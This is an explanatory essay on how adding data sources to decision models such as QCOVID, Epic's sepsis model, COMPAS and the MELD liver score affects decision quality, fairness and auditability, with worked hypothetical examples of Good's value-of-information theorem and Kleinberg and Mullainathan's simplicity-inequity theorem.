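# Decision Models That Add More Data Sources: Better Decisions Against Harder Auditing

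## What adding a data source means and who has to follow the decision

A decision model is a formula or program that turns information about a case into a score, prediction or recommendation that people act on. Doctors have used such models for decades. One of them, the Child–Pugh score, grades how advanced a patient's liver disease is. It uses three blood measurements (bilirubin, albumin and clotting) and two bedside findings (fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by the failing liver), each of which earns one, two or three points. A patient with a bilirubin of 40 micromoles per litre and an albumin of 3.0 grams per decilitre gets two points for each. If clotting is in the mildest band and there is no fluid or confusion, those three add one point each, for a total of seven. A doctor can add up the score by hand, and a relative with the points table can check it.

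England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned the QCOVID model in 2020 to estimate an adult's risk of catching covid-19 and then dying of it or needing hospital care. It uses 40 inputs, according to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*. Clift, Coupland and colleagues developed it in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (2020), taking most of the inputs from general practitioners' records. They took data on chemotherapy, radiotherapy and transplants from linked hospital records, and a deprivation score from the patient's postcode and the 2011 census. They fitted separate equations for men and women, and modelled the effects of age, weight and deprivation as curves. According to *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm*, the scores added about 1.5 million people to the national shielding list. The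 government advised patients on this list to stay at home, and hardly any of those added could have recalculated their own scores.

An input is one piece of information that a model uses about a case, such as age or a blood result. A data source is where inputs come from. For example, the general practitioner's record supplies QCOVID with dozens of inputs, while the census supplies one. The target is what the model is built to predict, which for QCOVID is death or hospital admission.

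### Three ways for a model to grow

People say a model "uses more data" when it has more inputs, draws on more sources, or has inputs that interact more. These changes often happen together, but they cause problems for different people.

Adding inputs from a source already in use makes the list to check longer. Checking it is tedious, but each item is still a line in a record the doctor has open, and a patient can look at it and object that the diagnosis is wrong.

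A single input from a new source can cause more difficulty than ten more from an existing one, because the new source has its own maintainer, its own date of last update and its own errors. QCOVID's deprivation score describes an area of about 120 households by its rates of unemployment, overcrowding, and car and home ownership. A well-off person in a poor area gets the area's score and cannot correct it, since nothing in their personal record is wrong. Clift and colleagues treated a condition missing from the record as one the patient did not have, so someone whose diagnosis never reached the database was counted as not having the condition. To find such cases, an auditor needs access to every source and has to learn what a blank means in each.

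Interactions need no new information at all. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In a plain points score with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

one more unit of $x_1$ always adds $w_1$, whoever the patient is. Add an interaction,

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2,$$

and the same unit adds $w_1 + w_{12}x_2$. If $x_1$ stands for diabetes and $x_2$ for age, nobody can say how much diabetes adds to the score until they know how old the patient is. Five inputs allow 10 such pairs and 40 inputs allow 780. Clift and colleagues tested only a modest set, such as whether diabetes, asthma or epilepsy matters more at some ages than at others. Other methods leave the choice to the fitting procedure. Version 2 of the sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, has 66 inputs, which its developers drew from 900 candidates, as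 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and wherever a tree splits on one input and then on another, the two can interact without anyone having decided that they should.

Interactions between inputs mainly burden whoever must explain a single score. An auditor can compare thousands of predictions with later outcomes whether or not the inputs interact. Counting inputs is therefore a crude way to judge how hard a model is to follow.

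### Publishing, understanding, explaining and checking

"Transparency" covers at least four activities, and an institution can do one of them well while neglecting the others.

Publishing a formula means letting outsiders read its inputs and weights. The legal case for doing so is broad. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) credits disclosure with promoting accountability, improving decisions, exposing bias and letting people challenge errors. These benefits all depend on readers being able to use what the institution has published.

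Understanding a formula means being able to follow, in general, how it gets from inputs to output. A formula is opaque to anyone who cannot do this. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. QCOVID's equations may be clear to a statistician and opaque to the family doctor who reads out the result. The sociologist Jenna Burrell called one form of opacity "technical illiteracy". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses Burrell's point to separate systems that particular users cannot follow, where training helps, from systems that nobody can follow, including their developers, where it does not.

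Explaining one result means saying why this patient got this score. A person can understand the formula perfectly and still be unable to do this, because the fault may lie in the data entered that day. *Contextual Trust* (2023) sets out the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowledge of the rules a program follows, knowledge of the code that carries them out, and knowledge of one particular run. Only the last would reveal that a correct formula had been given someone else's blood result.

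Checking many results means comparing a model's outputs with what happened across a large number of cases. Clift and colleagues applied their equations to 2.17 million adults from practices whose records they had not used to fit them, sorted these adults into twenty groups by predicted risk, and compared the predictions with the observed rates in each group. Anyone with the predictions and outcomes could have done the same without seeing or understanding the equations. But predictions can closely match the observed rate in a group of a hundred thousand people and still be badly wrong about one of them.

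The US standards institute NIST uses slightly different categories in its risk framework, *AI RMF 1.0*. "Transparency" covers what happened in a system, "explainability" covers how it reached a decision, and "interpretability" covers why. The framework treats the testing of results separately, under validity.

Canada's visa system shows how much these activities can differ. The immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that a person can read from top to bottom. Reviewers at the National Research Council praised the tree's transparency but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain, and published both its impact assessment and the review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian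 immigration, and finds applicants exchanging guesses about the criteria. One traveller with 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover received a refusal citing insufficient assets, and a friend posted to ask how much would have been enough.

This is weak evidence against the tree. The tree never refuses anyone, and the officers who write the refusals do not see its rules. Only about 5% of the posts concerned this type of visa, and people who post on such forums are not a representative sample of applicants. The published assessment also gave little detail about which features the tree uses. The case does establish a narrower point that is more useful for hospitals. The department had answered its technical reviewers' questions, but applicants wanted to know why a particular file had failed and what would fix it, which a simpler model would not have told them.

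Auditability is how far someone who did not help develop a model can establish what the model did, why, and whether that was right. It depends on all four activities, so a published formula is not enough on its own.

### Clinicians, families and auditors

Clinicians often decide under time pressure. Under *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy from NHSBT, which runs organ donation in the UK, transplant centres have 45 minutes to answer any offer of a liver, and in deciding they must review the donor's medical and social history. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score for every patient every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. No clinician in that position is going to study 66 inputs. They need to know whether the result fits the patient, and whether something the model lacks should change the plan. For mental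 health screening, *From Explainability to Action* (2025) recommends a one-paragraph summary or a simple dashboard over a detailed chart of every input's weight. Clinicians also differ in how easily they can question an alert. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) contrasts a senior cardiologist with an overburdened junior doctor, who may have neither the time nor the confidence to do so.

A family needs reasons that it can recognise and dispute. Relatives can recognise a reason that refers to something they know about the patient, such as a failing kidney or a long-standing dread of ventilators. They can dispute a reason that contains a fact that could be false or a priority they could reject. "The score was 41" gives them nothing to recognise or dispute. Relatives are easy to forget, but they may also have evidence that no database has, which matters most for models that estimate what an unconscious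 patient would have wanted. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* points out that designing explanations around the clinician can leave the person whose life is at stake with little or no account of the decision, even though this design seems natural because the clinician decides.

An auditor reviews the decision afterwards, usually with more time and no patient waiting. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) reports that auditors and regulators need to compare cases and to trace both the model's outputs and the human decisions that followed. In practice, the institution has to keep the inputs as they stood on the day, the model version, the score, what the clinician did with it and what happened to the patient. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a standard of this sort, "reviewability", under which an institution keeps the records needed to review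 single decisions and the whole process. An audit is useful because it covers many cases, so an auditor can discover that a score runs too low for one ethnic group, which no family could detect from its own case. However, the auditor will probably never notice that one man's diagnosis was missing, even though his daughter would spot it at once.

Real hospitals involve more parties than these. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) followed the development of a system that classified covid-19 patients for intensive care, and found that developers, medical experts, decision makers and the wider audience each needed a different explanation. Giving everyone all the information doesn't help either. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites evidence that too much information makes users worse at catching a system's errors.

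### What the model predicts, and what it should

All three audiences may want to contest the choice of target, which they can't do by checking the arithmetic. The example here uses one donated liver and three patients, with invented figures for how long each can expect to live.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
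| B | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 8 |

If the liver should go to whoever will die soonest without it, A gets it. If it should go to whoever will live longest afterwards, B gets it. If it should add the most years of life, C gets it. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that the MELD score, which most countries have relied on, predicts survival on the waiting list and so ranks patients by urgency. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the UK compared the three aims, known as need, utility and benefit, in a simulation, and since 2018 has ranked patients by years gained, using a score with 28 inputs. Better data would make every figure in the table more accurate, but it would not settle which aim to choose.

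Choosing inputs also involves value judgments, even in very short formulas. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the standard equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Its developers wanted the estimates to be as close as possible to measured kidney function, and they included a term for race (Black or non-Black) because it brought them closer. Guidelines recommended the equation with this term until 2021. Major hospitals began to challenge the term in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without it. The eligibility threshold is another value judgment, since someone has to decide how low the estimate must fall before a patient qualifies for a transplant. The race term stayed in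 the formula for years, although any doctor could see it there.

Accuracy is different from ethical soundness, which is how well decisions meet the moral standards that apply to them. Here those standards are the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit and fair treatment. Much of the literature discusses a trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. NIST acknowledges that organisations might face this trade-off, and *"Just" accuracy?* examines it using liver allocation as an example. The harder question is about ethical soundness and auditability. When a model uses more information about a person, do its decisions become ethically sounder, and do clinicians, families and auditors become less able to tell whether they have? If both happen, how much ethical soundness is worth giving up for auditability, or the reverse?

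## How an added input improves decisions, and when it stops doing so

An added input improves decisions only by changing some of them. If doctors would treat every patient the same way with or without a new blood test, the test may make their forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't help any patient.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. In his example, a bettor who knows only that the champion jockey is riding a horse can calculate its chances from that fact just as correctly as a bettor who knows much more can from all of their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and shows that Leonard Savage, Frank Ramsey and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had reached similar results earlier.

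### Good's theorem

Good compared choosing after seeing an input with choosing without it. The difference in expected utility is the value of information, $V$:

$$V=\sum_{x}P(x)\,\max_{a}\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_{a}\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;0$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as starting ventilation or withholding it, and $s$ is a fact the decision-maker does not know, such as whether the patient would accept ventilation. The utility $u(a,s)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ when $s$ is true. $P(s)$ is the probability of $s$ before anyone looks at the input. The input takes one of several values $x$, such as "refusal on file" or "no refusal on file", with probability $P(x)$, and $P(s\mid x)$ is the probability of $s$ once that value is known. $\max_a$ means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and each $\sum$ adds over the possibilities. The first term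 is therefore the expected utility of choosing the best action after seeing the input, and the second is the expected utility of choosing the best action without seeing it.

The proof uses the fact that a decision-maker can always ignore the input and take the same action whatever its value. That policy yields the second term, because averaging $P(s\mid x)$ over all values of $x$ gives back $P(s)$. Choosing the best action for each value does at least as well, and does better only when no single action is best for every value.

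Good applied the result to evidence already in hand by treating a look at one's own records as an observation. A hospital should therefore consult its files as long as the drawbacks of doing so are negligible. If an input has larger drawbacks, such as expense, delay or loss of privacy, it is worth having only when $V$ outweighs them. Loss of auditability is also a drawback, but the calculation includes it only if someone puts a figure on it.

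### One hundred patients and two inputs

In a hypothetical example, 100 incapacitated patients need long-term ventilation, and 60 of them would accept it. The hospital does not know which 60. A decision is right if it matches what the patient would have chosen, so treating everyone produces 60 right decisions out of 100.

Input A is an earlier refusal in the patient's record. Of the 30 patients who have one, 20 would still refuse ventilation now and 10 would accept it. Of the other 70, 50 would accept. If the hospital withholds ventilation from the 30 and treats the 70, it is right 20 + 50 = 70 times. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, $V$ is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which means ten more patients in every hundred get what they would have wanted.

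Input B, perhaps an earlier stay in intensive care, splits the remaining 70 into two groups of 35. In one group 28 would accept, and in the other 22. Before B, the hospital's best estimate of the chance of acceptance was 71% for all 70. Now it is 80% for one group and 63% for the other. These forecasts are better, with an average squared error about 4% lower. But both figures are above half, so B changes none of the hospital's decisions, and the hospital is still right 20 + 28 + 22 = 70 times.

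So far the two kinds of mistake have counted equally, but a hospital might count wrongly withholding ventilation as four times as bad as wrongly giving it, since doctors can stop a ventilator later but cannot reverse a death. If $q$ is the probability that a patient would refuse, the expected harm is $q$ for treating and $4(1-q)$ for withholding, so withholding is better only if $q$ is above 0.8. Among patients with a refusal on file, $q$ is 20/30, or 0.67, so the hospital should treat them too, and A no longer changes any decision. Following A anyway would do 60 units of harm (ten wrongful withholdings at four units each, plus 20 wrongful treatments at one unit each), compared with 40 for treating everyone.

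A hospital more concerned about unwanted treatment might count wrongly treating as twice as bad as wrongly withholding treatment. It should then withhold treatment whenever $q$ is above one third. B then affects the decision again, because 13 of the 35 patients in its second group (37%) would refuse. The table gives the total harm when the hospital uses its information as well as possible, with the less serious mistake counted as one unit.

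| How the hospital weighs mistakes | No inputs | Input A | Inputs A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrongly withholding four times as bad | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly treating twice as bad | 60 | 50 | 46 |

The patients and the data are the same in every row, so whether an input is worth adding depends on a moral judgment about mistakes. An institution that has not made this judgment cannot know whether a new data source would improve its decisions. Totals like these also don't show who suffers the mistakes. An added input can change who suffers them even when the total stays the same.

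### Why extra inputs can make decisions worse

Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker has the right value for $P(s\mid x)$. Developers have to estimate it from past patients, and each added input divides those patients into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 combinations, so a hospital with 1,000 past cases has fewer than one per combination on average.

Rare inputs are especially likely to mislead. If an input has no bearing on patients' wishes, 40% of patients who have it would refuse ventilation, as in the whole group. But if the hospital has seen only five such patients, there is a 32% chance that most of them refused, which would make the input look like a reason to withhold ventilation. With 50 past patients, the chance falls to about 6%. A developer who screens hundreds of rare inputs will find many that look useful by chance. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues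 (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, removed very rare features from their survey data because they had seen chance correlations make the predictions worse.

Measurement error does less damage if the decision-maker allows for it. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's result also holds for uncertain evidence, provided the decision-maker treats it as uncertain. Mistaking a bad record for an accurate one can make decisions worse. Suppose a second hospital's files are so muddled that a refusal on file has no connection with what the patient wants. Of its 30 patients with a refusal on file, 18 would accept ventilation, the same 60% as among everyone else. If this hospital copies the first one's rule, it decides correctly for 12 of these patients and 42 of the others, a total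 of 54, which is six fewer than if it had ignored the files.

Adding inputs also creates more chances for data-entry errors. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, relies on a questionnaire with up to 137 variables. According to *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), people with long criminal histories have sometimes received low risk scores, and errors are common in data that staff enter by hand.

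A redundant input repeats information the model already has. If a model already includes a diabetes diagnosis, an insulin prescription may add almost nothing, yet someone still has to collect, update and check it. An outdated input is more dangerous because it used to work. A refusal written by a healthy person fifteen years ago may be a poor guide to the same person's wishes today. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change while every record stays accurate. In *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning*, Hessulf, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used Swedish records from 2010 to 2020 and found that calendar year was among the strongest predictors of survival. Either care or record-keeping had changed within the decade, and a model fitted to those years includes no data from later ones.

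The theorem also assumes that using an input does not alter it. Suppose input A comes from relatives instead of the record, and families learn that the hospital withholds ventilation whenever they report a refusal. If the relatives of ten patients who would accept ventilation report refusals that never happened, the hospital has 40 reports, half of them true. Acting on them gives the right decision 20 + 40 = 60 times, which eliminates the whole gain from A. The hospital might never find out, since the patients cannot speak for themselves.

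Hessulf and colleagues warn that relying on a single tool risks making its predictions come true. If doctors stop resuscitating patients with low scores, those patients die, and the data then appear to confirm the scores.

### What hundreds of inputs added in older tests

Most published tests compare forecasts, not decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about $V$, but they show how quickly the gains from extra inputs shrink.

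*Predicting recurrent cardiac arrest in individuals surviving Out-of-Hospital cardiac arrest* (Hellsén, Rawshani and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,098 Swedes who left hospital alive after a cardiac arrest. The researchers tried to predict who would die or have another arrest within a year, as about 18% did. Their model with 886 inputs from several national registers had an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with only the 15 most important inputs reached 0.69. The researchers needed the full set to find those 15, but a hospital that uses the shorter model does not have to collect the other 871.

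For survival in the first 30 days, there was no gap. Hessulf and colleagues had 55,615 cases and 393 inputs, and both the full model and one with ten inputs had an AUC of 0.97. The two strongest predictors were whether the patient had a heartbeat and whether the patient was conscious on reaching hospital. The developers advise against using the model for patients who arrive conscious or with a heartbeat, because doctors should always admit them. Much of the 0.97 therefore comes from separating out patients whose treatment is not in doubt, and the result doesn't show whether the other 383 inputs would help with the remaining patients.

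A later version of the model shows that AUC can miss errors that matter to a decision. In *Prediction of survival in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Sultanian, Lundgren and colleagues (2024) got an AUC of 0.94 from five inputs and 0.96 from forty. But versions with fewer than eight inputs underestimated survival among patients whose chances were between 0 and 10%, the range in which doctors consider stopping treatment. The researchers settled on eight inputs, which barely changed the AUC compared with five but could affect whether a doctor continues treatment.

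Even an accurate score often doesn't change the decision. Araz Rawshani, who leads the Swedish group, told the University of Gothenburg's news site Akademiliv that the tool's answer often strengthens an opinion the doctor already holds. Such an answer may save time or spare the doctor some anguish, but in Good's formula it has the same value as input B.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data about 4,242 American families. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables covering each child's life, mostly up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The organisers scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect accuracy.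 The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with four inputs chosen by an expert did almost as well. Three inputs described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

The COMPAS comparison is better known and harder to interpret. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions nearly equalled COMPAS, which they described as having 137 inputs. The simple model was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, raised two objections in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. The more serious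 is that the COMPAS risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 serve to assess defendants' needs. If equivant is right, the study compared two inputs with six and doesn't show whether 130 more would have helped. Equivant also suspected that the two-input model fitted its own test data too closely, but this objection is weak because a formula with two inputs has little room to overfit a large sample.

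Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested added inputs more directly in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Using records from another risk tool, they fitted one model to five facts about each offender and a second to those five plus ten more, such as work, education and drug use. The ten extra inputs hardly improved the yes-or-no predictions. Few offenders had more than a 50% chance of reoffending, so the best guess in both models was "no" for nearly everyone. But the larger model was better at ranking offenders by risk, which makes the extra inputs worth having for an agency that must decide who gets a limited number of supervision places.

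### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

Six outcomes were too few to show whether the Fragile Families result was typical, so Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes. They started from more than 15,000 features, trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and compared the best one with a single-input model. The best model's median advantage in $R^2$ was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the single-input model did better.

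Height at fifteen was one of the few outcomes with a large gain. A model using only the child's sex had an $R^2$ of 0.33, and the winning model reached 0.62. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at nine to the sex-only model by hand, it also reached 0.62, so the thousands of other available features added nothing further.

These results come from about 2,100 families, and none of the models used more than 50 features at once. With so few cases, it is hard to separate real patterns from chance variation using a complicated model. Cantrell and colleagues expect that flexible models may gain more from national registers.

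*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that asked 147 researchers to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The researchers could use survey answers from a panel in which 1,382 people had known outcomes, and some could also use a government register covering about six million people. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect model has an F1 of 1.

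For people in the survey, a model using basic facts such as age, partner, education and existing children scored 0.25. A model using only whether and when the person intended to have a child scored 0.64. The best entry scored 0.76, and only 38% of entries beat the intentions-only model. When the organisers retrained two strong models without the intentions data, their scores fell substantially, so nothing else in the survey could replace that data.

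Despite the register's size, its best model predicted less accurately than the survey's, with an F1 score of 0.59. Births were rarer in the register, which lowers F1, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after the organisers adjusted for this. Beyond about 100,000 people, more register data brought only marginal gains. Language models and other newer methods did not beat older ones based on decision trees, though the entries date from 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since.

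Combining the two sources improved prediction. When Sivak and colleagues fed the register model's predictions into the survey model, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people covered by both sources. They attributed the gain partly to the extra variables and partly to the larger number of people in the register model's training data. The test group had at most 395 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. No data source could remove all of the remaining error. In a simulation where the only unknowns were chance events in conception, pregnancy and contraception, even a model given every relevant fact scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey group.

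In the births contest, a question about people's own plans was more useful than decades of official records about them. Signs of a good recovery could likewise be a new kind of evidence for doctors caring for patients who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Lagebrant (2025), in *Prediction of good functional outcome decreases diagnostic uncertainty in unconscious survivors*, reports that predicting a good recovery reduces uncertainty about these patients. The value of these predictions depends on how often they lead doctors to continue treatment they would otherwise have stopped.

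## How leaving inputs out can treat people unfairly

An input that adds almost nothing to a model's overall accuracy can still determine which patients get treated. Leaving it out hurts the people it would have helped, and most of them may belong to one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give the example of a college that stops reading application essays to keep admissions simple. Applicants from poorly funded schools who write excellent essays no longer get credit for them. If such schools produce fewer strong writers on average, the college also gains a reason to mark down everyone who attended one, because it can use the school to predict the quality of the unread essay.

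### The theorem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan start with a true score $f(x)$, the value of selecting a person with inputs $x$. In a hospital, this might be the chance that a treatment helps. Everyone belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D, but two people with the same inputs have the same true score whichever group they belong to.

D is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have the inputs that go with high values. Let $\mu(x,A)$ be the share of the whole population that belongs to A and has inputs $x$, and define $\mu(x,D)$ in the same way. The theorem requires that whenever $f(x)>f(x')$,

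$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)}>\frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

In words, the ratio of A's members to D's rises with every step up in value.

A simplification sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average of their true values. Each cell must fix some inputs and leave the rest open, as in "diabetic, any age, any blood pressure". Dropping an input from a model creates such cells, as does a short decision tree. At least one cell must contain people with different true values, since otherwise everyone's score would equal their true value.

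The institution fills its places from the highest-scoring cell down. Efficiency is the average true value of the people it selects, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

The first result is that for every simple rule, there is a more complex rule that strictly improves on it. The second is that adding only group membership to a simple rule that ignores it raises efficiency and lowers equity. An institution that cares only about efficiency gains nothing from using group membership when it has the true score, but it does gain when it uses a simple rule instead.

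### Twenty places and one hundred candidates

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 20 treatment places and 100 candidates. A blood test separates strong candidates, who have a 0.8 chance of benefiting, from weak ones, who have a 0.4 chance.

| | Strong (0.8) | Weak (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 |
| Group D | 20 | 30 |

A has twice as many strong candidates as D but only a third as many weak ones, so the disadvantage condition holds. The hospital could fill its places in four ways, drawing lots between candidates with equal scores.

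| Rule | Average value of those treated | Expected share of places for D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test | 0.64 | 50% |
| Ignore the test but use group membership | 0.72 | 0% |
| Rank by the full score | 0.80 | 33% |
| Take D's strong candidates first | 0.80 | 100% |

If the hospital ignores the test, all 100 candidates form one cell with an average of (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.64, and D can expect half the places. The second result appears when the hospital adds only group membership, which splits the cell in two. A's average is 0.72 and D's is 0.56, so all 20 places go to A, including some to weak candidates, and D's 20 strong candidates get none.

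Ranking by the full score instead of ignoring the test puts the 60 strong candidates at the top. This helps more patients, raising the average to 0.8, but only 20 of the 60 belong to D, so D's expected share of places falls to a third.

The last rule in the table, which uses the test and group membership together, beats the simple rule on both measures. The theorem guarantees that some more complex rule will do this, but not that the full score will. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example, the full score also loses to a simple rule on equity. A hospital therefore can't cite the theorem as proof that using all its data will make its decisions fairer.

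The improved rule could also admit candidates from A and still beat the simple rule. Giving 12 places to strong candidates from D and eight to strong candidates from A produces an average of 0.8 and a 60% share for D. But under the theorem's measure of equity, more places for D is always better, so a 100% share ranks above 60%. Few people would call it fair to turn away all 40 of A's strong candidates when they would benefit just as much as D's.

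The proof works by taking people out of cells whose averages differ from their true values. A cell that mixes both groups contains either someone from D whose value is above the cell's average or someone from A whose value is below it. Giving that person a separate cell moves the member of D up the ranking or the member of A down, and either change raises both measures. The hard case is a rule whose mixed-value cells each contain only one group, as happens when the hospital adds only group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some member of A must then outrank a member of D who has identical inputs. In the example, a strong candidate from A scores 0.72 and an equally strong one from D scores 0.56. Putting D's strong candidates in their own cell gives them their true score of 0.8, which places them ahead of A.

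### When an institution starts to want the group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite evidence from hiring that fits the second result. Some US localities stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, hoping to help people who had them. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess at the records they could no longer see.

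Group membership can even be the most useful single fact about a person when it has no effect on the true score. Suppose patients come from two equal groups, A and D, and qualify for treatment if at least two of three independent tests are positive. Each test is positive for 90% of A and 10% of D. A hospital has places for half the patients and can look up only one fact about each. If it looks up one test result and selects the patients who tested positive, 91% of them will qualify. If it looks up the group and selects A, 97% will. These figures are extreme, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan use such examples only to prove that these cases exist. But the example shows how requiring a very short model can push an institution towards the input that people most object to.

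### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that $f$ measures what the institution should care about and that everyone's inputs are accurate. It also assumes that the institution knows the average value in every cell, which is unlikely if it has seen very few patients from D.

The definition of simplicity excludes many medical scores. A weighted sum such as the Child–Pugh score can give people many different totals, and a total need not equal the average value of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such scores.

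D can have a lower average value than A without counting as disadvantaged. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which A's average is slightly higher, at 0.182 against 0.174. Yet D has the higher average both among people with a favourable first input and among those with an unfavourable one. In this population, adding group membership to a score that uses only the first input raises both efficiency and D's share, the reverse of the second result.

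The improved rule may also be illegal, since it can treat people with identical test results differently because of their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions are already allowed to consider some groupings, such as living in a disadvantaged area. The guarantee does not hold where the law forbids using the group. In the hospital example, a third of the strong candidates and three quarters of the weak ones are from D. Any rule that ignores the group and selects more strong candidates therefore reduces D's expected share, so the hospital has to choose between the two aims.

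### Adding sex to the US liver score

The US uses the MELD score to rank liver transplant candidates by urgency. Until July 2023, the score relied on blood measurements of bilirubin, clotting, sodium and creatinine. Creatinine indicates kidney function, but it also depends on muscle, and women have less muscle on average. A woman therefore tended to get fewer points than a man whose kidneys worked as badly as hers. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women's transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD was introduced and 14% lower under MELD.

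In the new version, MELD 3.0, the US transplant network added sex, albumin and interaction terms, recalculated the existing weights, and lowered the highest creatinine value that counts from 4.0 to 3.0 milligrams per decilitre (Plasencia, 2025, *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*). Women get 1.33 extra points (Duong, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Reply*).

The gain from the change went mostly to women, which a measure of overall accuracy doesn't show. The score's C-statistic, which here means much the same as AUC, rose only from 0.862 to 0.869, according to Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022). The *Validation* study reports that the new score correctly reclassified 15% of women and only 4% of men.

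MELD 3.0 fits the theorem only loosely. The theorem assumes that group membership makes no difference once the other inputs are known. Under that assumption, adding only group membership to a simple score hurts the disadvantaged group. With MELD, the same creatinine reading can mean worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, so adding sex corrects a misleading measurement and moves women up the transplant list.

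Three groups have compared results before and after the change. Plasencia counted the reasons people aged 12 or over left the waiting list in the year before and the year after. Healio (2024) reports a study by Allison Kwong and colleagues of survival 90 days after joining the list. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, looked at adults' survival after 180 days. The table gives their results in that order.

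| Measure | Women, before → after | Men, before → after | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the list that were for a deceased donor's liver | 59.5% → 65.8% | 65.1% → 67.7% | 5.6 → 1.9 |
| Survival at 90 days | 86.5% → 90.9% | 90.2% → 92.6% | 3.7 → 1.7 |
| Survival at 180 days | 92.9% → 92.3% | 93.9% → 92.8% | 0.95 → 0.51 |

Di Napoli and colleagues correctly conclude that MELD 3.0 did not close the survival gap between men and women, but their figures show that the gap shrank by almost half, because men's survival fell more than women's. Their comparison is also flawed because they describe both periods as 443 days long, while the dates they give cover about 324 days before the change and 417 after it.

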